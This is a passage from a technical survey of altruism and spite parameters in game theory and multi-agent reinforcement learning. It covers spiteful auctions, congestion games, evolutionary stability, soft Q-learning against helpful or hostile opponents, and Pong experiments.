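Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, worked out the equilibrium when all bidders are equally spiteful and do not know each other's values. Their bidders weigh their own profit against their competitors' losses, which is formula B with λ between −1 and 0. They also studied first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. With two bidders whose values v are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bids in terms of formula A are:

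- first-price: (1 − λ)v/(2 − λ)
- second-price: ((1 − λ)v − λ)/(1 − 2λ)

Spite raises bids in both auctions, which is good for the seller. The next table shows the seller's average revenue under these formulas.

| Bidders' motive | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| λ = −1 in formula A | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Only to hurt the other bidder | 0.67 | 0.67 |

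First-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue when bidders are selfish, a classic result of auction theory. Brandt and colleagues found that even slight spite makes the second-price auction bring in more, and that the two become equal again only when bidders stop caring about their own profit. Raising a bid can hurt the rival in either auction by taking the item away, but in a second-price auction it can also make the rival pay more. Letting bidders know each other's values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones.

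Morgan and colleagues analyse a case of one-sided tuning in which the player bids honestly in a second-price auction and the opponent has λ = −1. The opponent's best bid is (v + 1)/2, halfway between its own value and the highest possible value. On average, the player's profit falls from 0.167 to 0.042, and the opponent's own profit falls from 0.167 to 0.125. Hostility reduces the opponent's profit here because the player keeps bidding honestly, which is its best strategy whatever the opponent does. In the quantity game, by contrast, the player responded to aggression by producing less.

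Unequal spite can also send the item to the wrong bidder, as Sharma and Sandholm point out. In the one-sided case, an opponent that values the item at 0.2 bids 0.6 and beats a player that values it at 0.5. They also conclude that very unequal spite makes first-price auctions the more profitable kind, but this conclusion rests on a faulty equilibrium. When the player is selfish and the opponent has λ = −0.5, the player bids at most 0.5 under their formulas, while the opponent bids up to 0.67. An opponent planning to bid 0.67 could bid slightly over 0.5 instead and be just as sure of winning, while paying less.

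People in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than selfish theory predicts. Economists often attribute this to risk aversion, since a higher bid makes winning more likely. Morgan and colleagues note that risk aversion can explain overbidding in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones, where selfish bidders do best by bidding their true value whatever their attitude to risk. Their spite model also fits the finding that people overbid less in English auctions, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. Spite has no effect there until only two bidders remain, because earlier dropouts don't set the final price. *Spite vs. risk*, an experiment designed to separate the two explanations, found spite more convincing.

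### Altruism and spite in traffic

With many agents, the usual measure of efficiency is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the minimum total cost a central planner could achieve. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves that minimum.

Suppose drivers can choose between two roads. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do, so it takes 30 minutes if half the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and everyone spends 60 minutes. A planner would send half the drivers down each road, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these two averages, 60/45, or 4/3.

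Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, add regard for others to this kind of model. Each driver minimises its own delay plus λ times the delay that it causes others. (They write β for this coefficient.) In the example, λ = 0.5 sends a third of the drivers to the fixed road and cuts the average to about 47 minutes, and λ = 1 achieves the planner's 45. When delays rise in a straight line with traffic, they proved that the price of anarchy is at most

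4/(3 + 2λ − λ²)

The worst-case ratio of average travel time at equilibrium to the best a planner could achieve is 4/3 for selfish drivers and 1 for full altruists. For spiteful drivers, it reaches 2.29 at λ = −0.5 and grows without limit as λ approaches −1. Suppose the fixed road takes only 30 minutes. At λ = −0.5, every driver may still stay on the crowded road for 60 minutes, because each subtracts half of the 60 minutes of delay they add to others and so counts the trip as 30 minutes, the same as the fixed road. A planner could get the average down to about 26 minutes.

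Chen and Kempe proved that, for a much wider range of delay curves, the total delay at equilibrium is at most 1/λ times the minimum possible when λ is positive. In their model, each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, and an equilibrium minimises a single quantity for the whole network. The bound follows because that quantity always lies between λ times the total delay and the total delay itself.

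The result changes when there are only a few drivers and each one noticeably affects the roads. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, restate a theorem by Caragiannis and co-authors for such games, again with straight-line delays. The worst case is

(5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ)

which rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 3 for full altruists, so altruism makes the guarantee worse.

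Chen and colleagues show how this can happen with three drivers, six roads and two possible routes for each driver. If all three take their shorter routes, nobody shares a road and each has a delay of 3. If all three take their longer routes, they slow each other down and each has a delay of 9. A driver who then switches to the shorter route would cut its own delay to 8 but add 1 to the others' combined delay. A selfish driver would switch, but a fully altruistic one (λ = 1) would not, because the total delay stays the same. All three can therefore remain at a total delay of 27 when 9 is possible. Altruistic drivers can reject a switch that doesn't reduce the total delay, even when several switches together would help everyone.

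When agents split a fixed bill, the same mechanism can make equilibria arbitrarily inefficient. Suppose ten offices share an internet line costing K dollars, and another line that could serve all of them costs $100. A selfish office leaves the shared line once its tenth of the bill exceeds $100, so the offices can't all stay at equilibrium if K is above $1,000. But leaving pushes an office's share onto the other nine, and the office gives this more weight as λ rises. At λ = 0.9 nobody leaves until K exceeds $10,000, and at λ = 1 nobody ever leaves alone, however expensive the shared line is. This example reaches Chen and colleagues' general bound on inefficiency, which is n/(1 − λ) for n agents with the same coefficient.

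These are worst cases, and the best equilibrium tends to improve. For the few-driver games, Chen and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium has a cost at most 2/(1 + λ) times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as λ rises. So altruism makes better outcomes possible but doesn't ensure that agents reach them. In simple load balancing, where each agent picks one machine for its job, altruism improves even the worst case, with a bound of 4/(3 + λ) if agents do not randomise. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* extends the analysis of few-driver games to strongly spiteful drivers.

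Altruism can also remove equilibria. Hoefer and Skopalik found in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that when drivers trade off selfish and social goals, there is often no equilibrium in which every driver sticks to one route, but one always exists if the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic.

Real traffic would probably mix motives, for instance if a city programmed self-driving cars to reduce congestion while human drivers looked after themselves. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, compares the worst congestion in such a mixture with the congestion when everyone is selfish. In the networks Brown studied, the potential harm from altruistic cars is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic, vanishes as their share approaches zero or one, and grows with the steepness of the delay curves.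 *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) examines when altruistic cars are guaranteed to help. An average λ is therefore a poor summary of a mixed population. Chen and colleagues cite a result that the price of anarchy can be unlimited in a mixture of fully altruistic and selfish drivers, even when nearly all the drivers are altruists.

### Which settings survive selection

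If agents with different values of λ compete and the successful ones multiply, some values may drive out others. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, studies a community of populations that differ in their degree of spite, β = −λ. Each individual inherits both a degree of spite and a fixed action, cooperate or defect, and multiplies at a rate equal to its tuned payoff.

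In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the selfish population (β = 0) wins, but the most spiteful one (β = 1) wins when the payoffs are 4, 3, −2 and −3. Defectors take over in both games, and everyone's tuned payoff becomes (1 − β)P, where P is the payoff for mutual defection. The tuned payoff is then highest at β = 0 if P is positive and at β = 1 if P is negative. Karev reports that selection favours no value of β in a third game, with payoffs of 3, 1, 1 and −5, but the same reasoning implies that selfishness should eventually win there too, because P is 1.

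The winner therefore depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the first game doesn't change anyone's best reply, but it makes P equal to −2, so spite would win. This happens because Karev's populations grow according to their tuned payoffs, as if a spiteful animal had more offspring because it enjoyed its neighbours' misfortune. If growth depended on base payoffs, β would make no difference, since it doesn't affect what anyone in the model does.

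In another method, the indirect evolutionary approach, an agent's coefficient determines its actions and its base payoff determines its success. Bester and Güth (1994) used this method in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* to show that the outcome depends on whether actions are strategic substitutes or complements. When one agent does more, the other does less if actions are substitutes and more if they are complements.

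Outputs in the quantity game are strategic substitutes, because a firm cuts its output when the other expands. The λ of −1/3 that the two owners chose for their managers also survives selection, since a firm with any other λ earns less against a rival with −1/3. Prices are usually strategic complements. Suppose two firms with no costs set prices, and each sells 12 − 2p + p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is the other's. If one firm raises its price, the other does best to raise its own. A similar calculation gives a stable λ of +1/3, and each firm earns 33.75, compared with 32 if both were selfish. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises related results, in which altruism can be stable when each agent's activity benefits the other, and spite can be stable when it harms the other.

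An agent can also gain by being altruistic towards selfish agents. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) gives an example in which one agent, responsible for a large share of a network's traffic, greatly improves its own result this way. In other games, no single parameter value prevails. In *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, Konrad (2002) found that a particular mixture of altruists and envious people is stable in contests, and that both types do better than a population of narrowly rational individuals.

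Family ties are another source of positive coefficients. In biology, Hamilton's rule predicts that an animal will help a relative when r times the benefit exceeds the cost, where r measures how closely related they are. This is the prisoner's dilemma threshold with r in place of λ. Milchtaich gives values of 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings, and notes that r can be negative in small populations, which makes spite possible. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, full siblings would be playing Chicken, while half-siblings would be exactly at the point where defection stops being dominant.

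The results for the two firms also depend on each firm knowing the other's coefficient. Suppose the opponent in the quantity game has λ = −1 but the player believes it is selfish. The player produces its usual 4 units and the opponent produces 6, which leaves a profit of 2 per unit. The opponent earns 12, compared with 16 if it had been selfish and 18 if the player had known it was hostile.

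## Putting the sign in the opponent's decision rule

An opponent that has no payoffs of its own and maximises c·u_P responds only to the sign of the constant c, as long as it always chooses perfectly. It can be partly helpful only if it makes mistakes.

### Friend or foe

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, used the sign alone. The designer tells a learning agent to treat the other agent as either a friend or a foe. The learner estimates Q(s, a, b), the value of taking action a in state s while the other agent takes b. To update these estimates it also needs V(s), the value of being in state s, and here the label matters:

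- friend: V(s) = the largest Q(s, a, b) over all pairs of actions
- foe: V(s) = the highest average that the learner can guarantee by randomising, whatever b turns out to be

In heads or tails, the friend rule gives +1 and the foe rule gives 0. No opponent can push the learner's average below the foe value, but the learner may get less than the friend value even with a friend, because the two may fail to coordinate.

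The label describes what the learner assumes about the other agent, which may be wrong. It also allows nothing between the two extremes.

### Making help and harm a matter of degree

A standard model of mistakes is the logit rule, in which an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. Let u(b) be the player's expected payoff when the opponent takes action b, and let ρ(b) be the probability of b under the opponent's reference policy. The opponent takes b with probability

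π(b) = ρ(b) · exp(β·u(b)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the player always picks heads and the reference policy is a fair coin, the opponent's behaviour changes gradually with β:

| β | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opponent picks heads | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The same rule follows from a trade-off between results and effort. Suppose that departing from the reference policy has an information cost, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

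KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(b) · log(π(b)/ρ(b))

This is zero when π equals ρ and grows as they move apart. Going from a fair coin to 88% heads, for example, costs 0.33. The opponent then considers

(average of u under π) − (1/β) · KL(π, ρ)

and maximises it if β is positive or minimises it if β is negative. When β is negative, −1/β is positive, so departing from ρ raises the total, which a minimising opponent wants to avoid. The cost therefore discourages departures from ρ whatever the opponent's motive, and the logit rule is the exact solution for both signs.

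Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, use this trade-off to define friendly and hostile environments. Their test is whether the environment reacts to the player's strategy. In one example, a slot machine with two arms puts a reward behind one of them in each round. Its reference policy favours the second arm, 60% to 40%. The machine can respond to the player's probabilities but not to the actual pull. One player tosses a fair coin every round, while another pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. With a reward worth 1, the logit rule implies these averages:

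| Machine's β | Coin-tossing player | Predictable player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Both players pull each arm about half the time, but the machine can exploit or assist only the predictable one. A player therefore benefits from being predictable when the machine is collaborating, but should be harder to predict when it is opposing them.

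If both agents use the logit rule and each responds to the other's actual probabilities, they are in a logit equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 under the name quantal response equilibrium. Their agents all prefer higher payoffs for themselves, so β is positive. A negative β on the player's payoff fits the same framework, because it is equivalent to a positive β for an opponent whose payoff is −u_P.

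### Two-player soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning began as a method for a single agent that maximises its reward minus an information cost. Grau-Moya and colleagues extended it to two agents with separate costs. Write β_P for the player's inverse temperature and β_O for the opponent's. Starting from a given state, a pair of policies is worth the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ R_t − (1/β_P)·log(π_P/ρ_P) − (1/β_O)·log(π_O/ρ_O) ]

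where R_t is the player's reward at step t. Each logarithm compares the probability of the chosen action with its probability under the reference policy, and averages out to a KL divergence. The player chooses π_P to maximise the whole expression. The opponent maximises the same expression if β_O is positive and minimises it if β_O is negative.

If the player is perfectly rational (β_P infinite), the game becomes zero-sum as β_O goes to minus infinity and becomes a team game as β_O goes to plus infinity. When β_O is zero, any departure from the reference policy would carry an infinite penalty, so the opponent acts at random and the player faces an ordinary one-agent problem.

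The paper then argues that every such game has a single value. The argument begins with any guess at the value of each state. An update replaces each guess with the result of one step of best play plus γ times the guessed value of the next state. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one update, because the guesses enter only through the term with γ, and taking a maximum or minimum can't widen a gap. With γ = 0.9, fifty updates shrink any difference to about half a percent of its original size. This makes the update a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess.

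The answer should also be the same whether the player or the opponent optimises first. This holds for a helpful opponent because both agents maximise the same expression. For a hostile opponent, it follows from the minimax theorem, which applies because the expression is concave in the player's probabilities and convex in the opponent's.

To carry out the update, Grau-Moya and colleagues give two formulas:

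Q_P(s, a) = (1/β_O) · log Σ_b ρ_O(b)·exp(β_O·Q(s, a, b))

V(s) = (1/β_P) · log Σ_a ρ_P(a)·exp(β_P·Q_P(s, a))

Q_P(s, a) is meant to be the value of the player's action a after allowing for the opponent's response. The player then applies the logit rule to Q_P. The opponent applies it to Q_O, which allows for the player's response in the same way. After each step of play, the method adjusts its estimate for the actions just taken:

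Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α·[R + γV(s′) − Q(s, a, b)]

Here s′ is the new state and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. Each update under Littman's foe rule requires solving a small optimisation problem, whereas this method only requires summing exponentials.

### Testing the formulas on heads or tails

Heads or tails has one state and one step, so Q is the payoff of +1 or −1. With β_P = 1, β_O = −1 and fair coins as reference policies, Q_P is −log[(e + 1/e)/2] = −0.434 whichever side the player picks, so V is also −0.434. The same calculation from the opponent's side gives +0.434. The two values should be equal, and by symmetry the true value is 0.

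The error is in Q_P. The formula solves the opponent's problem separately for each of the player's actions, so the opponent can choose one mixture of heads and tails when the player picks heads and another when the player picks tails. In a game with simultaneous choices, the opponent has to choose a single mixture in response to the player's probabilities. The appendix proves that the order of optimisation doesn't matter when the policies are independent, but then derives the formulas by letting the agent in the inner optimisation respond to the other's realised action.

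So −0.434 is the value of a different game, in which the player reveals a choice first and the hostile opponent then mismatches it 88% of the time. If the opponent reveals first, the value is +0.434. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which agents take turns, so alternating a softened maximum with a softened minimum is correct there. The paper also finds that the softening makes planning easier. The number of simulated steps needed to estimate a state's value to within ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, whereas no known algorithm for the unsoftened problem guarantees polynomial growth in the worst case.

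The correct equations for simultaneous choices are short. Let m be the player's lean towards heads, the probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let n be the opponent's lean. The player expects n from heads and −n from tails. Under the logit rule, the player's odds of picking heads are therefore exp(2β_P·n) to 1, which gives

m = tanh(β_P·n)

The same reasoning for the opponent gives

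n = tanh(β_O·m)

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its input. Suppose the opponent is hostile and the player leans towards heads, so m is positive. Then the second equation makes n negative, and the first makes m negative, which is a contradiction. A lean towards tails also leads to a contradiction. The only solution is m = n = 0, where both agents toss fair coins and the value is 0.

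With a helpful opponent, m = n = 0 is still a solution, but there may be others. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a small lean m by the player produces a lean of about β_O·m in the opponent, which produces a lean of about β_P·β_O·m in the player. If β_P·β_O is at most 1, the lean dies out. If the product is greater than 1, the lean grows, and the equations have two more solutions, in which both agents lean towards heads or both towards tails.

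| β_P = β_O | Chance of heads in the heads-leaning solution | Average payoff | Value after information costs | Value according to the paper's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (no lean) | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

A mildly helpful opponent is therefore no use to the player in this game until β_P·β_O passes 1. Even then, both agents must favor the same side. At β = 2, if the player follows the heads-leaning solution and the opponent the tails-leaning one, the player averages −0.92, far worse than against an enemy. The paper's formulas do not make either agent favor a side, because Q_P is the same for heads and tails. Both agents therefore toss fair coins at every setting and average 0, although the formulas predict a value close to 1 when β is large.

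A fair coin happens to be the correct policy against a hostile opponent here. But the formulas also fail against a hostile opponent if its reference policy picks heads 90% of the time and the player's is still a fair coin. With β_P = 20 and β_O = −20, they make both agents pick heads 90% of the time. The opponent, which is meant to be hostile, then matches the player in 82% of rounds and gives it an average payoff of +0.64, although the formulas put the value of the game at −0.91. Under the correct equations, the player picks heads 52.7% of the time and the opponent 50.1%. Grau-Moya and colleagues used only uniform reference policies, so they would not have encountered this case.

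### What remains of the unique value

The claim of a unique value survives in full for hostile opponents, provided the update uses independent policies. Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, proved it for both finite and infinite games. In each state, they showed that the value and both agents' strategies are unique as long as both inverse temperatures are finite. Their formula places the player's probabilities inside the exponential:

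(1/β_O) · log Σ_b ρ_O(b)·exp(β_O·Σ_a π_P(a)·Q(s, a, b))

The opponent now responds to the player's average behaviour, so each agent's policy depends on the other's and no formula gives both directly. Savas and colleagues instead solve a convex optimisation problem in each state, which standard solvers do reliably. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) describes a similar approach by Cen and co-authors, who broke the long game into a series of one-step games and solved them in turn. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) also uses a contraction to prove that games with a hostile opponent and such costs have exactly one equilibrium.

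For a helpful opponent, only part of the claim holds. The highest value the two agents can reach together is unique, and the contraction argument works for it. But several pairs of policies can reach it, and other equilibria can have lower values. At β_P = β_O = 2, the heads-or-tails game has two equilibria worth 0.33 and one worth 0. Ortega and Legg, who study the one-step game with the same objective and the correct coupled equations, prove that an equilibrium always exists but do not claim that it is unique.

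In later work on learning, Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras found that the method performs poorly but gave a different reason. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2021) tested two-player soft Q-learning on five zero-sum games: three sizes of a pursuit game on a grid, a small soccer game, and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which an agent has to win four rounds in a row. The method did not converge to a Nash equilibrium in any of them. They attributed this to the fixed information costs, which hold agents near their reference policies.

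Fixed costs generally keep even the correct logit equilibrium away from the Nash equilibrium, but the example with the 90% reference policy shows that they can't be the whole explanation. Raising both inverse temperatures from 20 to 200 makes the costs ten times smaller, yet the formulas still have both agents picking heads 90% of the time. An appendix by Guan and colleagues repeats the faulty step of moving the opponent's minimisation inside the sum over the player's actions. It also presents the formulas for the two orders as equal, although they give −0.434 and +0.434 in heads or tails.

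Their algorithm avoids the problem. From time to time it computes Nash policies exactly and makes them the new reference policies, while gradually lowering both inverse temperatures towards zero. At zero, each agent follows its reference policy, and the faulty and correct formulas agree. In most of their experiments, the algorithm came slightly closer to the Nash equilibrium than Littman's earlier minimax method and took much less time.

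### Results on a grid and in Pong

Grau-Moya and colleagues first tried their method on a 5-by-6 grid. Each agent can move in four directions or pick up an object. The player gets +1 for picking up an object in a particular cell and −0.02 for each move. The agents can block each other by trying to enter the same cell, or a cell that the other has just occupied. A perfectly rational hostile opponent can always keep the player from the object, so the player can succeed against a hostile opponent only when that opponent makes mistakes.

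They fixed β_P at 20 and trained the agents at nine values of β_O, from −20 to 20 in steps of 5. The player earned high rewards with helpful opponents and low rewards against strongly hostile ones. Lowering β_P to 5 reduced the rewards slightly but did not change the pattern. Across a wider range of settings, the player did best when both parameters were large and positive.

For Pong, 13 numbers describe the state. Each agent has nine actions, and the reward is +1 when the player scores and −1 when the opponent does. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units maps the state to 81 Q-values, one for each pair of actions. With β_P at 20, the player's total reward was negative against an opponent with β_O = −50 and high when the opponent was weak or helpful. The paper also estimates an unknown β_O from the opponent's actions and uses the estimate to balance a game.

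The error in the derivation does not undermine these results, because they are measurements of what the agents earned. They show that raising β_O helps the player, which is mostly what a game designer needs to know, but not that the agents reached an equilibrium. In Pong the error probably matters little, since each action lasts only a moment and seeing the other paddle's latest move gives almost no advantage. It could matter more on the grid, where two agents can want the same cell at the same moment.

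### Risk and imaginary opponents

The expression (1/β)·log of an average of exponentials is older than soft Q-learning and comes from control theory, which deals with steering a system, such as an aircraft, despite random disturbances. Ordinary controllers minimise the average cost. Jacobson (1973) used an exponential of the cost instead, so that a controller could account for risk. Whittle (1981) generalised this work in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, with a parameter θ for which −θ measures aversion to risk.

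QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lesson in computational economics, gives the version for rewards. In the notation used here, a random reward X is worth

(1/β) · log(average of exp(βX))

At β = 0 this is the ordinary average. A negative β makes the agent averse to risk, and a positive β makes it seek risk. A bet that pays +1 or −1 on a fair coin is worth −0.434 at β = −1 and +0.434 at β = 1. The faulty formulas gave the same numbers for heads or tails because they treat the other agent's choice as a random event and β as the agent's attitude to that risk.

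The formula can also be read as a game in which nature is the opponent. Nature can change the true probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. It moves probability towards outcomes that hurt the agent if β is negative, and towards outcomes that help if β is positive. At β = −1, nature makes the agent lose the coin bet 88% of the time, and the value with the penalty included is again −0.434. A cautious agent facing a fair coin therefore values the bet as an ordinary agent would if a hostile opponent controlled the coin under the same penalty.

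For a reward that follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula simplifies to

μ + βσ²/2

so a hostile nature makes variable options less attractive and a helpful one makes them more attractive. Ortega and Legg tested this on a slot machine with four arms. The means rose in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the best arm on average was also the steadiest. They varied the machine's β from −3 to 3 and gave the player an inverse temperature of 30, which made it highly rational.

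Near β = 0, the player mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. As β rose, it switched to more variable arms, because the machine could improve those rewards at a lower cost. The simplified formula shows why: the steadiest arm is worth 0.2 + 0.5β and the most variable one −0.2 + 2β, so the variable one is better once β exceeds about 0.27. (The actual experiment cut off the ends of the bell curves, so its switching points may differ.)

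When β was negative, the player spread its pulls over several arms. If the arms' rewards are independent and the player pulls arm i with probability w_i, the correct equations give

Σ w_i·μ_i + (β/2)·Σ w_i²·σ_i²

The squares in w_i² make it worthwhile to spread pulls across several arms, just as an investor reduces risk by holding several shares. The faulty formula has w_i instead, so a highly rational player would almost always pull the single arm with the best score.

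Ortega and Legg also tested a player that tried to predict the labels of 25 data points with a simple classifier. An environment took the machine's role and chose the labels. At β = −0.1 it changed labels near the classifier's boundary, where errors were easiest to cause. At β = −1 it flipped nearly all the labels. A player that could respond did much better by randomising its classifier slightly.

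An agent's own information cost can also represent an opponent. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) shows that a single agent that maximises its reward minus a KL cost makes the same choices as one that faces an imaginary adversary. The adversary sees the agent's policy and then subtracts an amount of its choosing from the reward for each action, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. It does best by subtracting most from the actions that the agent has favoured most, relative to the reference policy. This gives the agent a reason to stay near the reference policy even if calculation takes no resources.

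An experiment by Savas and colleagues shows that such caution can help when a player's map is wrong. The player had to cross a 5 by 5 grid to a goal before a pursuer caught it. A perfectly rational player always won with the correct map, but never won when the experimenters added a wall on its route that the map didn't show. A player with an inverse temperature of 6 won about 20% of the time with the unexpected wall, but won about 15% less often than the rational player when the map was correct.

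### Motive and skill in the same number

The main limitation of β is that it combines how much the opponent cares about the player with how skillfully it acts. To separate them, let c measure how much the opponent cares, with negative values for hostility, and let κ > 0 measure its skill. If the opponent applies the logit rule to c·u_P, its choices depend on exp(κ·c·u_P), so β = κc and only the product affects its behavior. A skilled opponent that slightly wants to help behaves exactly like an unskilled one that strongly wants to help if κc is the same for both. Near β = 0, a hostile opponent with almost no skill is indistinguishable from a skilled one that doesn't care.

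If the opponent also has its own payoffs, its choices can reveal the difference. For example, an opponent might apply the logit rule to formula A, so that its choices depend on exp(κ·(u_O + λu_P)), and receive half a point whenever it picks heads. A skilled opponent with κ = 4 and λ = 0.1 has the same product κλ as a clumsy one with κ = 0.4 and λ = 1, but the half point affects the skilled opponent's choices more because it is multiplied by κ alone.

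| | Skilled, slightly friendly | Clumsy, very friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Picks heads when the player always picks heads | 94% | 73% |
| Picks heads when the player always picks tails | 77% | 35% |

The skilled opponent mostly collects its prize, while the clumsy one mostly follows the player, though unreliably. Without the prize, both would match a predictable player 69% of the time. Two parameters can therefore represent selfishness, which β alone cannot.

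Combining motive and skill in one parameter is a practical problem for the game balancing that Grau-Moya and colleagues have in mind. A beginner at Pong usually tries to win but misjudges the ball. An opponent with a slightly negative β_O moves almost at random, with a faint tendency to hurt the player, so it may be easy to beat without feeling like a beginner. Designers can weaken a hostile opponent in other ways. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), which trains agents to withstand interference, varies the adversary's temperature during training and compares this with varying how much force the adversary may apply to a simulated hopping robot. Limiting the force weakens the adversary without making its choices more random.

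The effect of a given β also depends on the units of reward. If a point in Pong counted as 10 instead of 1, a β_O of −5 would produce the same behaviour as −50 does now. So −20 on the grid and −50 in Pong can't be compared as degrees of hostility, even though both come from the same paper.

Skill can vary within a single game for the same reason. The logit rule makes an opponent more careful when its choice has a larger effect on the player's reward. Early in a Pong rally, one paddle movement hardly affects who will score, so even an opponent with a large β_O may wander, but the same opponent can play nearly perfectly just before the ball arrives.

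## What agents learn when trained at different settings

An equilibrium calculation assumes agents have found their best replies. Agents in training must learn what works from the rewards they happen to receive, so their behaviour can change with λ in ways the calculation does not predict.

### Pong at nine settings

In Tampuu and colleagues' Pong experiment, each paddle had its own Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action from the raw screen image. An agent could move up, move down, stand still or launch the ball. The agent that missed the ball always lost 1, and the scorer received ρ, which ranged from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25.

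This is formula A with both agents tuned. Suppose that in the base game the agent that misses gets −1 and the scorer gets 0. Adding λ times the other agent's payoff to each agent's own gives the agent that misses −1 + λ·0 = −1 and the scorer 0 + λ·(−1) = −λ, so ρ = −λ. Ordinary Pong is λ = −1, and at λ = 1 both agents lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

After 50 training epochs of 250,000 steps each, every pair played ten test games to 21 points:

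| λ | ρ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
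| 0.75 | −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| 1 | −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies are shortest in the middle of the scale. They shrink from about seven bounces to about four as λ rises to 0, lengthen slowly to six at λ = 0.5, and then jump to hundreds by λ = 0.75.

A rough calculation suggests why. An agent loses 1 for missing the ball at every setting, so its incentive to return the ball depends on the reward it expects afterwards. At λ = −1, two equal agents each expect about 0 from the rest of the rally, so a return saves about 1. At λ = 0, each has an even chance of losing 1 later in the rally, so a return saves only about 0.5, ignoring discounting. At λ = 1, the agent will lose 1 whoever misses, so a return only delays the loss. The delay matters little if the partner is about to miss, but a lot if the partner can keep the rally going. At the cooperative end, each agent's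 skill therefore gives the other more reason to return the ball, and this feedback could produce a sudden jump.

The long rallies came from one strategy, in which both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball back and forth horizontally. At the edge, a random action can push a paddle off course in only one direction, and the agent corrects it on the next step. The agents did not always reach this position, so the averages at λ = 0.75 and λ = 1 combine ordinary rallies with nearly endless ones. At 0.75, the spread is larger than the average.

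Serving changes at a different value of λ. The agent that has just scored must fire to restart play. During tests, 1% of actions were random and a quarter of those were "fire", so an agent that never chose to serve would still do so after about 400 frames. Serves took roughly that long at every λ from 0 upwards. No reward in the game is positive at these settings, so the agents lose nothing by leaving the ball out of play.

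The reluctance to serve comes from the base game and has little to do with cooperation itself. A pair that earned a shared point for every return would have good reason to serve at once. Tampuu and colleagues also considered rewarding both agents whenever the ball went out, but expected nothing interesting, presumably because both would let the ball pass. All of these are common-payoff games, in which the parameter gives the agents a shared goal and the base game determines what that goal is.

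Slow serving may also have contributed to the short rallies around λ = 0, because agents that wait to serve get less practice in a fixed number of training steps. It can't be the main cause, since the agents at λ = 1 also waited and had the longest rallies.

The ± figures show how much results varied between test games, not how much they would vary if the agents were trained again. A single odd training run could explain, for example, the peak in wall bounces at λ = −0.25. The setting at which long rallies appear may also depend on the learning algorithm. The competitive agents often predicted future rewards of about 0.5, although two equal opponents should expect about 0. Tampuu and colleagues suggested that more accurate estimates might produce clear cooperation at a less extreme setting.

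### Altruists, mixed groups and team spirit

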